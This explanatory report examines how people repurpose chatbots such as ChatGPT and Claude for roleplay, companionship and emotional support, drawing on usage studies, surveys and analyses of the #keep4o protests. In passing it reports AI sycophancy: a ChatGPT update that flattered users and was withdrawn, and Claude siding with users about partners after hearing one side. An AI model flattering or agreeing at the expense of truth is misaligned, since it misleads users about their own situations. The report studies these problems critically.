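# What unintended uses of AI models tell developers about what people value

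## What is repurposing, and what can it tell a developer?

Repurposing is the sustained use of a deployed AI model for something its developer did not design or promote it for. It happens mostly with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer for tasks such as writing, coding and explaining lab results. Some people use these models for roleplay, a kind of interactive fiction in which the model speaks as a character and the user usually does too. Others use them for companionship, as a friend, partner or regular confidant. Some build a persona, a stable character with a name, a voice and a history, and work to keep it consistent across conversations.

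Developers watch how people use their models and change the models in response. An unplanned use that many people keep up might show a need nobody had thought to meet. It might also show that the product has drawn people into a habit, that some of them are doing harm, or that someone has miscounted how often the use occurs. These explanations call for different responses, but the usage data can look much the same in every case.

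### Where repurposing begins and ends

Whether a use counts as repurposing depends on what the developer intended at the time, which can change. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use the model for "deeply personal advice", which "wasn't a primary focus" a year earlier. OpenAI permitted this use but hadn't planned for it. Three months later, it was becoming an intended use. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI gave preparing for a tough conversation with one's boss as an example of ChatGPT working well.

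Developers cannot tell whether a practice is harmful by checking it against the terms of service, because a practice can break the rules without doing harm. *Designing for Appropriation* (Dix, 2007) describes an office where logging in is slow, so one colleague logs in each morning and everyone else works under that login. This subverts the system's rules, but if the login exists for security and nobody leaves the machine unattended, it does no harm.

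Repurposing also differs from using apps sold as companions, such as Replika. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines apps marketed for companionship and excludes ChatGPT, though it accepts that some people use ChatGPT that way. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) instead defines companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it, because companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software. Under either definition, befriending a Replika is an intended use.

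In practice the two kinds of product overlap. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) asked 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users to rank sixteen roles for their chatbot, with 16 as the top score. ChatGPT users gave "assistant" an average of 14.2 and "friend" 7.2. Replika users gave "friend" 13.0 and "assistant" 10.0, and some repurposed their companion as a writing assistant. All the participants used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, so the figures describe heavy users. Research on companion apps can show how a relationship with a chatbot affects people, but not that people wanted one from a product that never offered it.

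### Lead users and appropriation

The advice for firms to study their users' improvisations is much older than chatbots. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, gave one version of it. In *Lead Users* (1986), he argued that most people cannot say what they need from a very novel product because they have no experience of the conditions it would serve. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), he backed this with psychology experiments in which people who had just seen a paper clip holding papers were less likely to think of bending it into a hook.

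His remedy was to look for lead users, whom he defined as users who have a need months or years before most of the market and stand to gain a lot from a solution. That expected gain often leads them to build the solution themselves, so a manufacturer can learn from both their need and their design.

Von Hippel and Glen Urban tested the method on software for designing circuit boards. They identified a trend towards packing components more densely, then screened 136 users and sorted them into 38 lead users and 98 others. Of the lead users, 87% had built their own design system, compared with 1% of the others. Experts from five lead-user firms drew up an ideal system, using only features that at least one of them already had working. When 71 users compared that design with their own system, the best commercial product and a specialised system, 78.6% ranked it first. They preferred it to the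 commercial product even at twice the price.

The specialised system shows a limit of the idea. One lead user had built it to lay out curved boards, which fit into the odd spaces inside compact products. It solved a problem for its builder, but most other users had no practical use for it, and 6.5% ranked it first. When someone builds a solution, that is good evidence that they need it but much weaker evidence that the need will spread. The method also works only if someone has already picked the right trend.

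Some people who keep companions on ChatGPT behave much like lead users. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) studied how they create, maintain and recover their companions, drawing on more than 41,000 forum posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. We can't tell from their effort whether they are ahead of other users or just unusual. Von Hippel's method is also harder to apply here. He tested whether other engineers preferred the new design, and an engineer choosing design software is probably a fair judge of what will help. It is less obvious that people who want a companion will benefit from one.

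Developers also don't always learn something new from what users invent. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) reports a study of 102 Australian libraries, 26% of which had modified their computer catalogues. Managers at two catalogue vendors judged about 70% of the modifications to be of at least medium commercial importance, but thought only 10–20% of the modifications contained information that was new to their firms. The vendors generally already knew about the need.

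Researchers in human-computer interaction study a broader phenomenon called appropriation. In what Salovaara (2008) describes as an often-used definition, Dourish's *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies* defines it as the way people adopt and adapt a technology and fit it into their working practice, including using it "for purposes beyond those for which it was originally designed". Dourish wrote about workplaces and asked which features of a system let people fit it to their own work. He took the value of that work for granted, which is reasonable for document management but less so for a nightly conversation with a persona.

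Dix turned appropriation into advice for designers. He argued that people who email themselves a link instead of bookmarking it have made the technology their own, and that the designer should not count this as a failure. One of his guidelines is to "learn from appropriation", and his example is onCue, a desktop tool that offered web services suited to whatever text a user had copied. An enthusiastic early user sometimes wanted to look up a name that was not in any document, so he would open an empty file, type the name and copy it. The designers had not foreseen this, and in the next release they added a box to type into.

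Dix saw that appropriation can also defeat a system's purpose. A salesman might enter a phantom order to hold stock for a loyal customer, which breaks the formal rules but may still serve the company. In a safety-critical system, though, people may need to operate the controls exactly as designed. The onCue user wanted to look up names before he found a way to do it, but a chatbot's replies can affect what the user wants next. Neither Dourish nor Dix was writing about that kind of tool.

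### Four readings of the same practice

Suppose someone keeps a persona in ChatGPT and talks to it most evenings. A developer could read this as a sign that the user has an unmet need and has improvised something that neither the product nor other people supply. The heavy users studied by Manoli and colleagues valued constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which few friends can provide. A developer who accepts this reading would do as Dix did with the type-in box and design for the practice, perhaps by improving the persona's memory and giving users fair warning before an update changes its character.

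The same evenings could come from a pull that the product itself creates through the developer's own choices, such as training the model to win approval. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to appeal to more people and made it riskier for some of them. A developer who suspects such a pull would first alter the product and see how much of the demand remained, because catering to the practice would only strengthen the pull.

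Some uses are harmful or abusive, whatever created the demand for them. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, wrote that the newspaper had identified nearly 50 cases of users who suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. That count doesn't measure how common such crises are among hundreds of millions of users, or how often the chatbot caused them, but it is enough to make the danger serious. A developer who sees a use this way would restrict it, however popular it is, by training the model to refuse or redirect it or by closing accounts. Restriction is easier to justify when the use harms someone other than the user.

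Finally, the developer may misjudge the size or nature of the practice. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "companion" when they described their chatbot in their own words. Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. People willing to share their chats may not be typical, though, and a single such conversation was enough to count.

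Labels can also mislead. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that many users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, described romantic roleplay with plots close to those of romantic fiction, whereas public discussion had assumed they wanted companionship. The volume of protest can be just as misleading. When users objected to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in early 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model daily, though Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people. A developer who suspects a measurement problem would count again, using more than one question, before changing anything.

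Several of these readings can be true at once. A lonely user may have a real need, a flattering model may deepen it, and a survey may overcount such users. A developer who mistakes a pull for a need builds more of the pull into the product, and one who treats a need as misuse takes away something people rely on.

### How use changes a model

Ratings are the most direct route. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can be one of those signals.

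Meta has published a more detailed account, for a product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, began with pairs of replies that trained annotators had ranked by how engaging they were. From these they trained a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a reply y in a conversation x. Training minimises the quantity

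−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the reply the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. A chat model then wrote several replies to each of a large set of real users' prompts, and the reply with the highest score became training material if it passed a threshold.

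Meta's team also selected training data by predicting whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes. A person who writes again that quickly may be delighted, upset or unable to stop, and the signal is the same in each case.

Next, the developer runs A/B tests, assigning users at random to the current model or a candidate and comparing the results. Meta's tests lasted a week and had two main measures. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and "depth" was the average amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight models released after launch did better than the model they were tested against, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

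The twelfth version was the exception. On user prompts, the reward model preferred its replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model, and they set a ceiling of 65% on that win rate. The test showed that actual engagement could fall short of predictions, but it could not show whether engagement served users' wellbeing, because both of its main measures counted engagement.

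Retention figures record whether people come back. OpenAI says it looks at daily, weekly and monthly return instead of judging success by time spent, because return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This measure works well for a user who wants a quick answer and then leaves. But someone who talks to a persona every evening also gets a perfect retention score, whether they return because it meets a need or because they find it hard to stay away. Ratings, A/B tests and retention figures all rely on some form of revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want.

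Usage studies work more slowly. Researchers sort a large sample of conversations by purpose and report what they find. In June 2025 Anthropic published one on what it calls affective conversations, which are personal exchanges with Claude motivated by emotional or psychological needs. It also stated that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection". Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the study the company's first formal acknowledgment that people use Claude this way. Such a study does not change the model by itself, but it can reveal a use the company had not thought to ask about and so lead its staff to write new tests or training data.

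Complaints come from people who care enough to write, so they don't represent users as a whole, but they are useful for learning why people object. They can also lead a company to act quickly, as when OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users objected to its removal.

The remaining route is policy, meaning the developer's rules on what users may do, how the model should behave and what can stop a release. In spring 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The update proved sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI withdrew it and changed its launch rules. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality can now block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

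## How common are roleplay, companionship and emotional support?

Published figures for these uses range from under 1% to more than half, depending on what the researchers counted and where. In company logs, roleplay and companionship appear to make up a small share of what people send to ChatGPT and Claude. In a survey of British adults, a third said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. These findings are compatible because a use can account for few messages and still involve many people.

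### ChatGPT

The most detailed figures for ChatGPT come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. It analysed a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample contained 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer accounts. No one on the team read the messages, and a language model assigned each one to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context.

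Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, which described the 1.9% as a share of conversations rather than messages, reported that OpenAI's researchers called it "fairly small".

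A small share of ChatGPT's traffic is still a lot of messages. National Review quotes the paper's opening, which gives 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. At that volume:

- relationships and personal reflection: 18 billion × 0.019 ≈ 340 million messages a week
- games and role-play: 18 billion × 0.004 = 72 million messages a week

We can't tell from either number how many people were involved. If everyone who discussed relationships or feelings sent ten such messages a week, the 340 million messages would come from 34 million people, or about 5% of users. If each person sent a hundred, the messages would come from 3.4 million people, or about 0.5%.

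Estimates depend on the choice of categories too. Chatterji and his co-authors also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do, and 11% of use was "Expressing", which OpenAI describes as usually involving personal reflection, exploration and play. The category covers any message that neither asks for information nor requests a task, so it would include a plain "thank you". But a lonely person's question about how to make friends counts as "Asking", so emotional use could exceed 11%.

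OpenAI has since turned the study into a running series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and groups them by broad topic. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of ChatGPT users above 1 billion and named multimedia as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, but gave no share for companionship or roleplay. The 1.9% and 0.4% figures are more than a year old, so multiplying them by today's traffic would be risky.

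### Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counts conversations instead of messages. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts, which only adults can hold, and analysed them with Clio, a tool that summarises conversations in anonymised groups. They excluded content creation, such as requests for stories or fictional dialogue, because they considered Claude a tool in those cases. They also excluded roleplays with fewer than four user messages.

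That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most involved interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together came to less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay to less than 0.1%.

These filters probably lower the figure for roleplay. Someone who writes a scene with Claude line by line, with each voicing a character, might count as a roleplayer or as an author who wants dialogue. Anthropic also attributes the very low figure for romantic and sexual roleplay to Claude's training, which discourages it, so that figure reflects what Claude will do as well as what people want.

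People who openly sought companionship from Claude tended to be facing persistent loneliness, existential dread or difficulty forming connections. But in some longer conversations, coaching or counselling turned into companionship, so developers can't assume that everyone who ends up treating the model as a companion was looking for one.

Anthropic also found that Claude pushed back, by refusing a request or challenging something the user had said, in fewer than 10% of companionship, counselling, coaching and advice conversations. It typically did so when users asked for dangerous weight-loss advice or a medical diagnosis, or expressed suicidal intent. Anthropic thought that infrequent pushback might let people talk without fear of judgement, but might also accustom them to "endless empathy" that few human relationships offer.

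The pushback rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations called for pushback. Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), gives some idea. It used an automated grader, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. In some of these, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

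To track mood, the 2025 researchers took conversations with at least six user messages, scored the users' messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and compared the first three with the last three. Conversations typically ended slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic found the absence of clear downward spirals somewhat reassuring, but warned that the method could produce the rise by itself, because people often open with a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language. The scores also measure what people wrote rather than how they felt, and don't show how their mood changed after the conversation.

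Other limits reduce how much a developer can learn from the study. Anthropic did not follow individual users across conversations, so it could not look for emotional dependency. The study covered only text, and its analysis of pushback and mood left out roleplay conversations because there were so few of them.

The 2026 study is the closest thing to an update, but it measures requests for personal guidance rather than emotional use. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In around 6% of these, users sought guidance about their own lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" More than half of the guidance conversations concerned health or careers, and only 12% concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the filtered sample. The 6% figure therefore doesn't show that emotional use had doubled from 2.9%.

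### Roleplay on open models

Usage looks very different on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and individuals access to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens of the service's traffic. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens on open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, followed by programming at 15–20%.

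The researchers did not see the text of the prompts or responses. OpenRouter passed about 0.25% of them through a Google classifier, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier received no more than the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so the label depended on how the prompt opened. The researchers then grouped Google's labels into broader categories. "Roleplay" combined role-playing games, creative dialogue and all adult content, whether or not the user was playing a character.

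Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as role-playing games. Another 15.6% fell under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. Aubakirova and her co-authors concluded that people were using the models more as game and character engines than for casual chat. That fits interactive fiction better than companionship, although the labels don't measure what a character means to someone who talks to it regularly.

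The 52% also applies only to open models, which carried about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on open models was roughly a sixth of all OpenRouter traffic. Some of that traffic may come from roleplay apps that developers run on top of an open model, and for the people using those apps, roleplay is the intended use. The study shows high demand for roleplay, but it can't show how much of that roleplay is repurposing.

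### Surveys and donated chat histories

Surveys count people, including those who use several chatbots or don't share their chats with researchers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, before a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

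Most people who did this (68%) used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% used AI designed for companionship. Younger people were more likely to have sought such interactions, and heavy AI users were 11 times more likely. The sample matched the population on census characteristics, but participants had signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, so they may have been more open to it than other people.

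Other surveys have found much higher rates. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a 2025 global survey in which 70.5% of respondents used AI for emotional support, and a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI "companion" and 52% were regular users. Only 33% of the teenagers used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or practising conversation, so having tried a companion doesn't necessarily mean that someone wanted it for those purposes.

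Estimates of strong attachment are much lower. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people.

Donated chat histories let researchers compare people and messages in the same data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT records under data protection law and share them. Each donor had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the group used ChatGPT far more than most people. GPT-4o then labelled about 756,000 turns, each a prompt and its reply, by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion.

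ChatGPT acted as a companion in 14.2% of all turns. For the average participant, the share was lower, at 9.1% in mid-2025, up from 5.7% in May 2024. The gap suggests that a few people accounted for many of the companion turns. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also found that emotional use was concentrated among a small number of users. Still, nearly 70% of participants had at least one companion turn in a month by mid-2025, up from around 40%.

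That last figure should be read with caution. The relationship labels matched human judgement 72% of the time, and participants averaged about 75 turns a month. If the classifier wrongly labelled one turn in a hundred as companionship, a person with 75 turns would have a better than even chance of being counted by mistake. People who talk to ChatGPT more also have more chances to be counted. The rise in the average share is harder to explain by these effects, so it is better evidence that companionship was growing among these users.

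### Why the figures differ

| Source | What was counted | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | Affective conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% |
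| Aubakirova and colleagues | Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | Roleplay | About 52% |
| Karnam and colleagues | Heavy users' ChatGPT turns | ChatGPT as companion | 14.2% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults, past year | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% |

Roleplay's share of chatbot use can vary greatly depending on whether one counts people, conversations or messages. If ten people each have one conversation, and nine ask a single question while the tenth plays out a story over 50 exchanges, roleplay accounts for 10% of people and 10% of conversations, but 85% of the messages they send (50 of 59).

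Tokens tilt the balance further, because OpenRouter counts the text a model takes in as well as the text it produces. To continue a story, a model normally needs the earlier part of it as input. If every message is 200 tokens long and the app sends the whole conversation each time, exchange number n uses 400n tokens. Fifty exchanges use

400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 510,000 tokens,

while the nine single questions use 3,600 between them. Roleplay now makes up more than 99% of the total, though still only one person in ten took part. Real apps often trim old text, which would reduce the effect.

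Long sessions are only part of the explanation. Programming uses even more text than roleplay. Aubakirova and colleagues found that coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. Counting tokens therefore overstates roleplay relative to quick questions and understates it relative to coding. Session length also can't account for the low figure on ChatGPT, since long roleplays would also raise roleplay's share of messages.

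A category's share can also change because other uses grow or shrink. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by late in the year, so roleplay could have grown quickly and still lost share. Shares also vary within the week. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use of Claude rises at weekends from a base of around 35%.

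Company figures also exclude some users entirely. OpenAI (2026) omits from Signals anyone who has declared an age under 18 or opted out of having their chats used for training. Teenagers are keen users of AI companions, and people who have intimate conversations with AI are probably more likely than most to opt out. If so, such logs would underrepresent both groups.

People may also turn to other models for restricted uses. More than 80% of Claude's traffic on OpenRouter concerned programming and technology, and very little was roleplay. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of traffic for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that dominated open-model use on the platform for much of the period. Closed models' share of OpenRouter's roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn. Aubakirova and her co-authors partly attribute the appeal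 of open models to their looser content filters.

Price could produce a similar pattern, because roleplay uses a lot of text and the study found that it is concentrated on cheap models. The data don't show whether individual users left one model for another, so they can't separate the two explanations. But a lab that trains its model to discourage sexual roleplay and then finds little of it in its logs has learned very little about how many people want it.

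### Why forum rankings put therapy first

OpenAI's message data show that for every message people send ChatGPT about relationships or personal reflection, they send roughly 40 asking for practical guidance, information or help with writing. A widely read 2025 Harvard Business Review article ranked "therapy and companionship" as the leading use of generative AI, but the ranking came from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora and does not match how people spend their time with ChatGPT.

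In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts made on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They argue that people post about what feels new or stirs strong emotion, and stop posting once a use becomes routine. Someone who feels that a chatbot understood them better than their family did may therefore be more likely to post than someone who got a working spreadsheet formula.

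The trends in the posts support this. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, even as programming came to dominate OpenRouter's traffic. Posts about Dungeons & Dragons and other role-playing games declined too. Some of those users may have moved to specialised forums, but either way the number of posts was a poor guide to the amount of use. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general population.

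Forum posts can show changes over time that a single snapshot of messages would miss. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that would have detected the increase by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. They also object to treating the 1.9% as a measure of importance, because a message count gives the same weight to a request for a recipe as to a message from someone who has nobody else to talk to.

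## What do these users say they want?

Message counts show that some people use ChatGPT for company, but not what they value about it. Many users began to explain this in August 2025, when they protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days but retired it from ChatGPT the following February, and the posts continued after that. Researchers have analysed these posts, along with Reddit communities where people discuss AI partners or share AI personas.

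### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers checked each post against ten categories. About 13% of the posts showed dependence on GPT-4o for work, about 27% showed attachment to it as a companion, and about 6% showed both.

People who relied on GPT-4o for work had spent time learning its quirks and building routines around them. One had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a "huge blow". Those who wrote about attachment tended to describe GPT-4o as an individual that no other model could replace. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to look for a substitute, and Lai argues that this is why so many pressured OpenAI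 instead of leaving.

The split between work dependence and attachment is rough. The study's codebook lists "parasocial bonding" (a one-sided emotional connection with the model) under work dependence, but the main text gives it as an example of attachment. Nearly 59% of the posts fit none of the ten categories.

Lai also had a program search the posts for phrases about lost choice and phrases about users' rights, consent or say in decisions, to test whether the two were linked. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of those that didn't. It appeared in 51.6% of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship had no significant link to loss of choice. So the protesters seem to have had a separate complaint about how OpenAI made the change. As one of them put it, "I want to be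 able to pick who I talk to."

But the 51.6% is only 16 of 31 posts. The whole sample came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28.1% of it. One account posted 79 times. Lai's calculation treats each post as separate evidence, so a few prolific people who often wrote about both coercion and rights could account for much of the link. The two ideas also overlap, since saying that a company forced something on you is close to complaining about your rights. The result shows how the protesters argued, but it is weaker evidence that losing the choice made them protest.

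*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for much longer, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify.

The most common theme, at 15.3% of posts, was OpenAI's handling of the controversy and whether users could trust the company. Experiences with GPT-4o came next at 14.9%, followed by organising the campaign (10.9%), user rights and AI governance (9.7%), and GPT-4o's distinctive value (9.5%). Changes to the model's behaviour accounted for 7.9% and the management of the transition for 6.7%. Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, which fits Lai's account of people who did not think a substitute was possible. The remaining 22.8% had no clear theme.

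About 40% of the posts included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and 48% included a specific demand. A post could include several reasons or demands, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason | Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% |
| Conversational style and quality | 30.6% | Access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
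| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | An end to interference with the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% | User control over the choice of model | 19.8% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% | An end to stigma | 12.9% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | Rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| Other | 1.6% | A fair transition | 11.6% |
| | | Long-term preservation | 3.5% |
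| | | Other | 1.4% |
| | | Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

Relationships were the most common reason, but only a little over a third of the posts that gave a reason mentioned them. Of the posts that asked for access to GPT-4o, 55.8% also asked for something else, such as an explanation from OpenAI or control over future changes. The demand about interference was partly about a practice that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025. When a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, ChatGPT could switch to another model, even if the user had picked a different one.

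Wu's figures for relationships are lower than Lai's as a share of all classified posts, although they look higher. Wu found that 14.6% of posts gave a relationship as a reason for keeping the model, while Lai found attachment in 27%. Lai counted any sign of attachment, whereas Wu counted only posts that used the relationship as an argument.

The order of the reasons is uncertain because several are within two or three percentage points of each other. Wu compared the labels that five models and one person gave to 200 posts and found moderate to good agreement on the main reasons. The themes and demands have not yet been checked this way.

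Posts also differed a lot by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours after the change, nearly all of them from X. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers were more likely to joke, insult someone or criticise OpenAI's decisions.

Naito relates this to a theory from cultural psychology that people in East Asia tend to define themselves through their relationships and people in the West through their independence. The study measured only the language of the posts, though, so the gap could also come from differences in who was posting or what they used ChatGPT for. The coding rules probably widened the gap, because Naito put emotionally ambiguous posts into the more emotional category, and these were more common in Japanese. Even if the true gap is smaller,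 a developer who reads only English complaints could underestimate attachment among users who write in other languages.

### What people with AI partners gain and fear

Users wrote the #keep4o posts in a moment of anger. The best source for everyday accounts of life with an AI partner is r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit group that had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues studied it for *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). They used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the group's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. A second model's labels agreed only moderately with Claude's, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

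Most of these relationships are repurposing in the strict sense, because they involve general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. ChatGPT came up as a companion in 36.7% of the posts, Claude in 3.5%, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Replika's users have their own forum, so we can't conclude that people in general prefer ChatGPT for romance.

Many members said they had not been looking for a partner. In 10.2% of the posts, writers said the relationship began unintentionally, usually while they were using the model for practical tasks. In 6.5%, they had sought one out. Most posts did not describe how the relationship started, and unplanned beginnings made up about 61% of those that did. One member worked with a companion, "Mac", on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry for several months before thinking of it as romance.

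These stories of unplanned beginnings are plausible, since Anthropic saw coaching conversations with Claude turn into companionship. But they are also customary in the group, where new members often stress that they weren't looking for companionship and aren't desperate. One wrote, "I'm not lonely. I have a family, hobbies, social connections". People who expect ridicule have a reason to tell the story this way. Even if every account is accurate, an unplanned beginning could mean that someone discovered a need they hadn't recognised, or that the model's behaviour drew them in.

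When members described benefits, they most often mentioned feeling less lonely (12.2% of posts), support at any hour (11.9%) and a safe place to express their feelings (9.9%). They also valued not being judged (5.0%). One member with borderline personality disorder said that always looking for hidden insults made talking to people exhausting. With the companion they could stop looking, which they said left them more energy for their human friends.

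The most common harm was emotional dependence, which appeared in 9.5% of posts. Some members lost track of what was real (4.6%) or avoided human relationships (4.3%). Others feared what the company might do. One asked whether the companion would become too expensive to keep or start including advertisements in its replies. Another had applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to GPT-4o. One member no longer found the companion comforting, because they could predict what it would say next and its sweet words sounded hollow.

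About one post in six dealt with model updates and loss. To protect a companion from changes, members saved important conversations and asked the model to describe its own style, so that they could paste the description into its instructions if the character drifted. They also told it when a reply sounded too sterile and praised it when the tone was right. People who do this have a fairly precise idea of the character they want. They are also training themselves to maintain it, so their effort is hard to separate from their attachment.

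25.4% of the posts described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a clear net harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that the posts are not a fair sample. The group welcomes positive accounts, its members' votes decide which posts rank highest, and people who were hurt may have left. The 71% of posts with "no harms" are those that didn't mention any. Similarly, the 72.1% of users described as single in the paper's summary include everyone who didn't mention a human partner.

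Outsiders may also misjudge what these communities talk about. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment. Among 970 posts that focused on the relationship itself, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%, and sex for 8%. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, sexual or intimate connection was the main motive in 3.2% of posts. The figures for sex are probably too low, because people may be less open about sex than about love, and 8.1% of posts in that community discussed censorship by the models. They still suggest that sex is not the main attraction for most people who post.

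### Personas, and what the model contributes

The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they found it derailed the group. In some other communities, it is the main topic. Lopez (2025) read hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes people who believe they have "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Lopez calls these spiral personas because their writing keeps returning to spirals, recursion and self-awareness.

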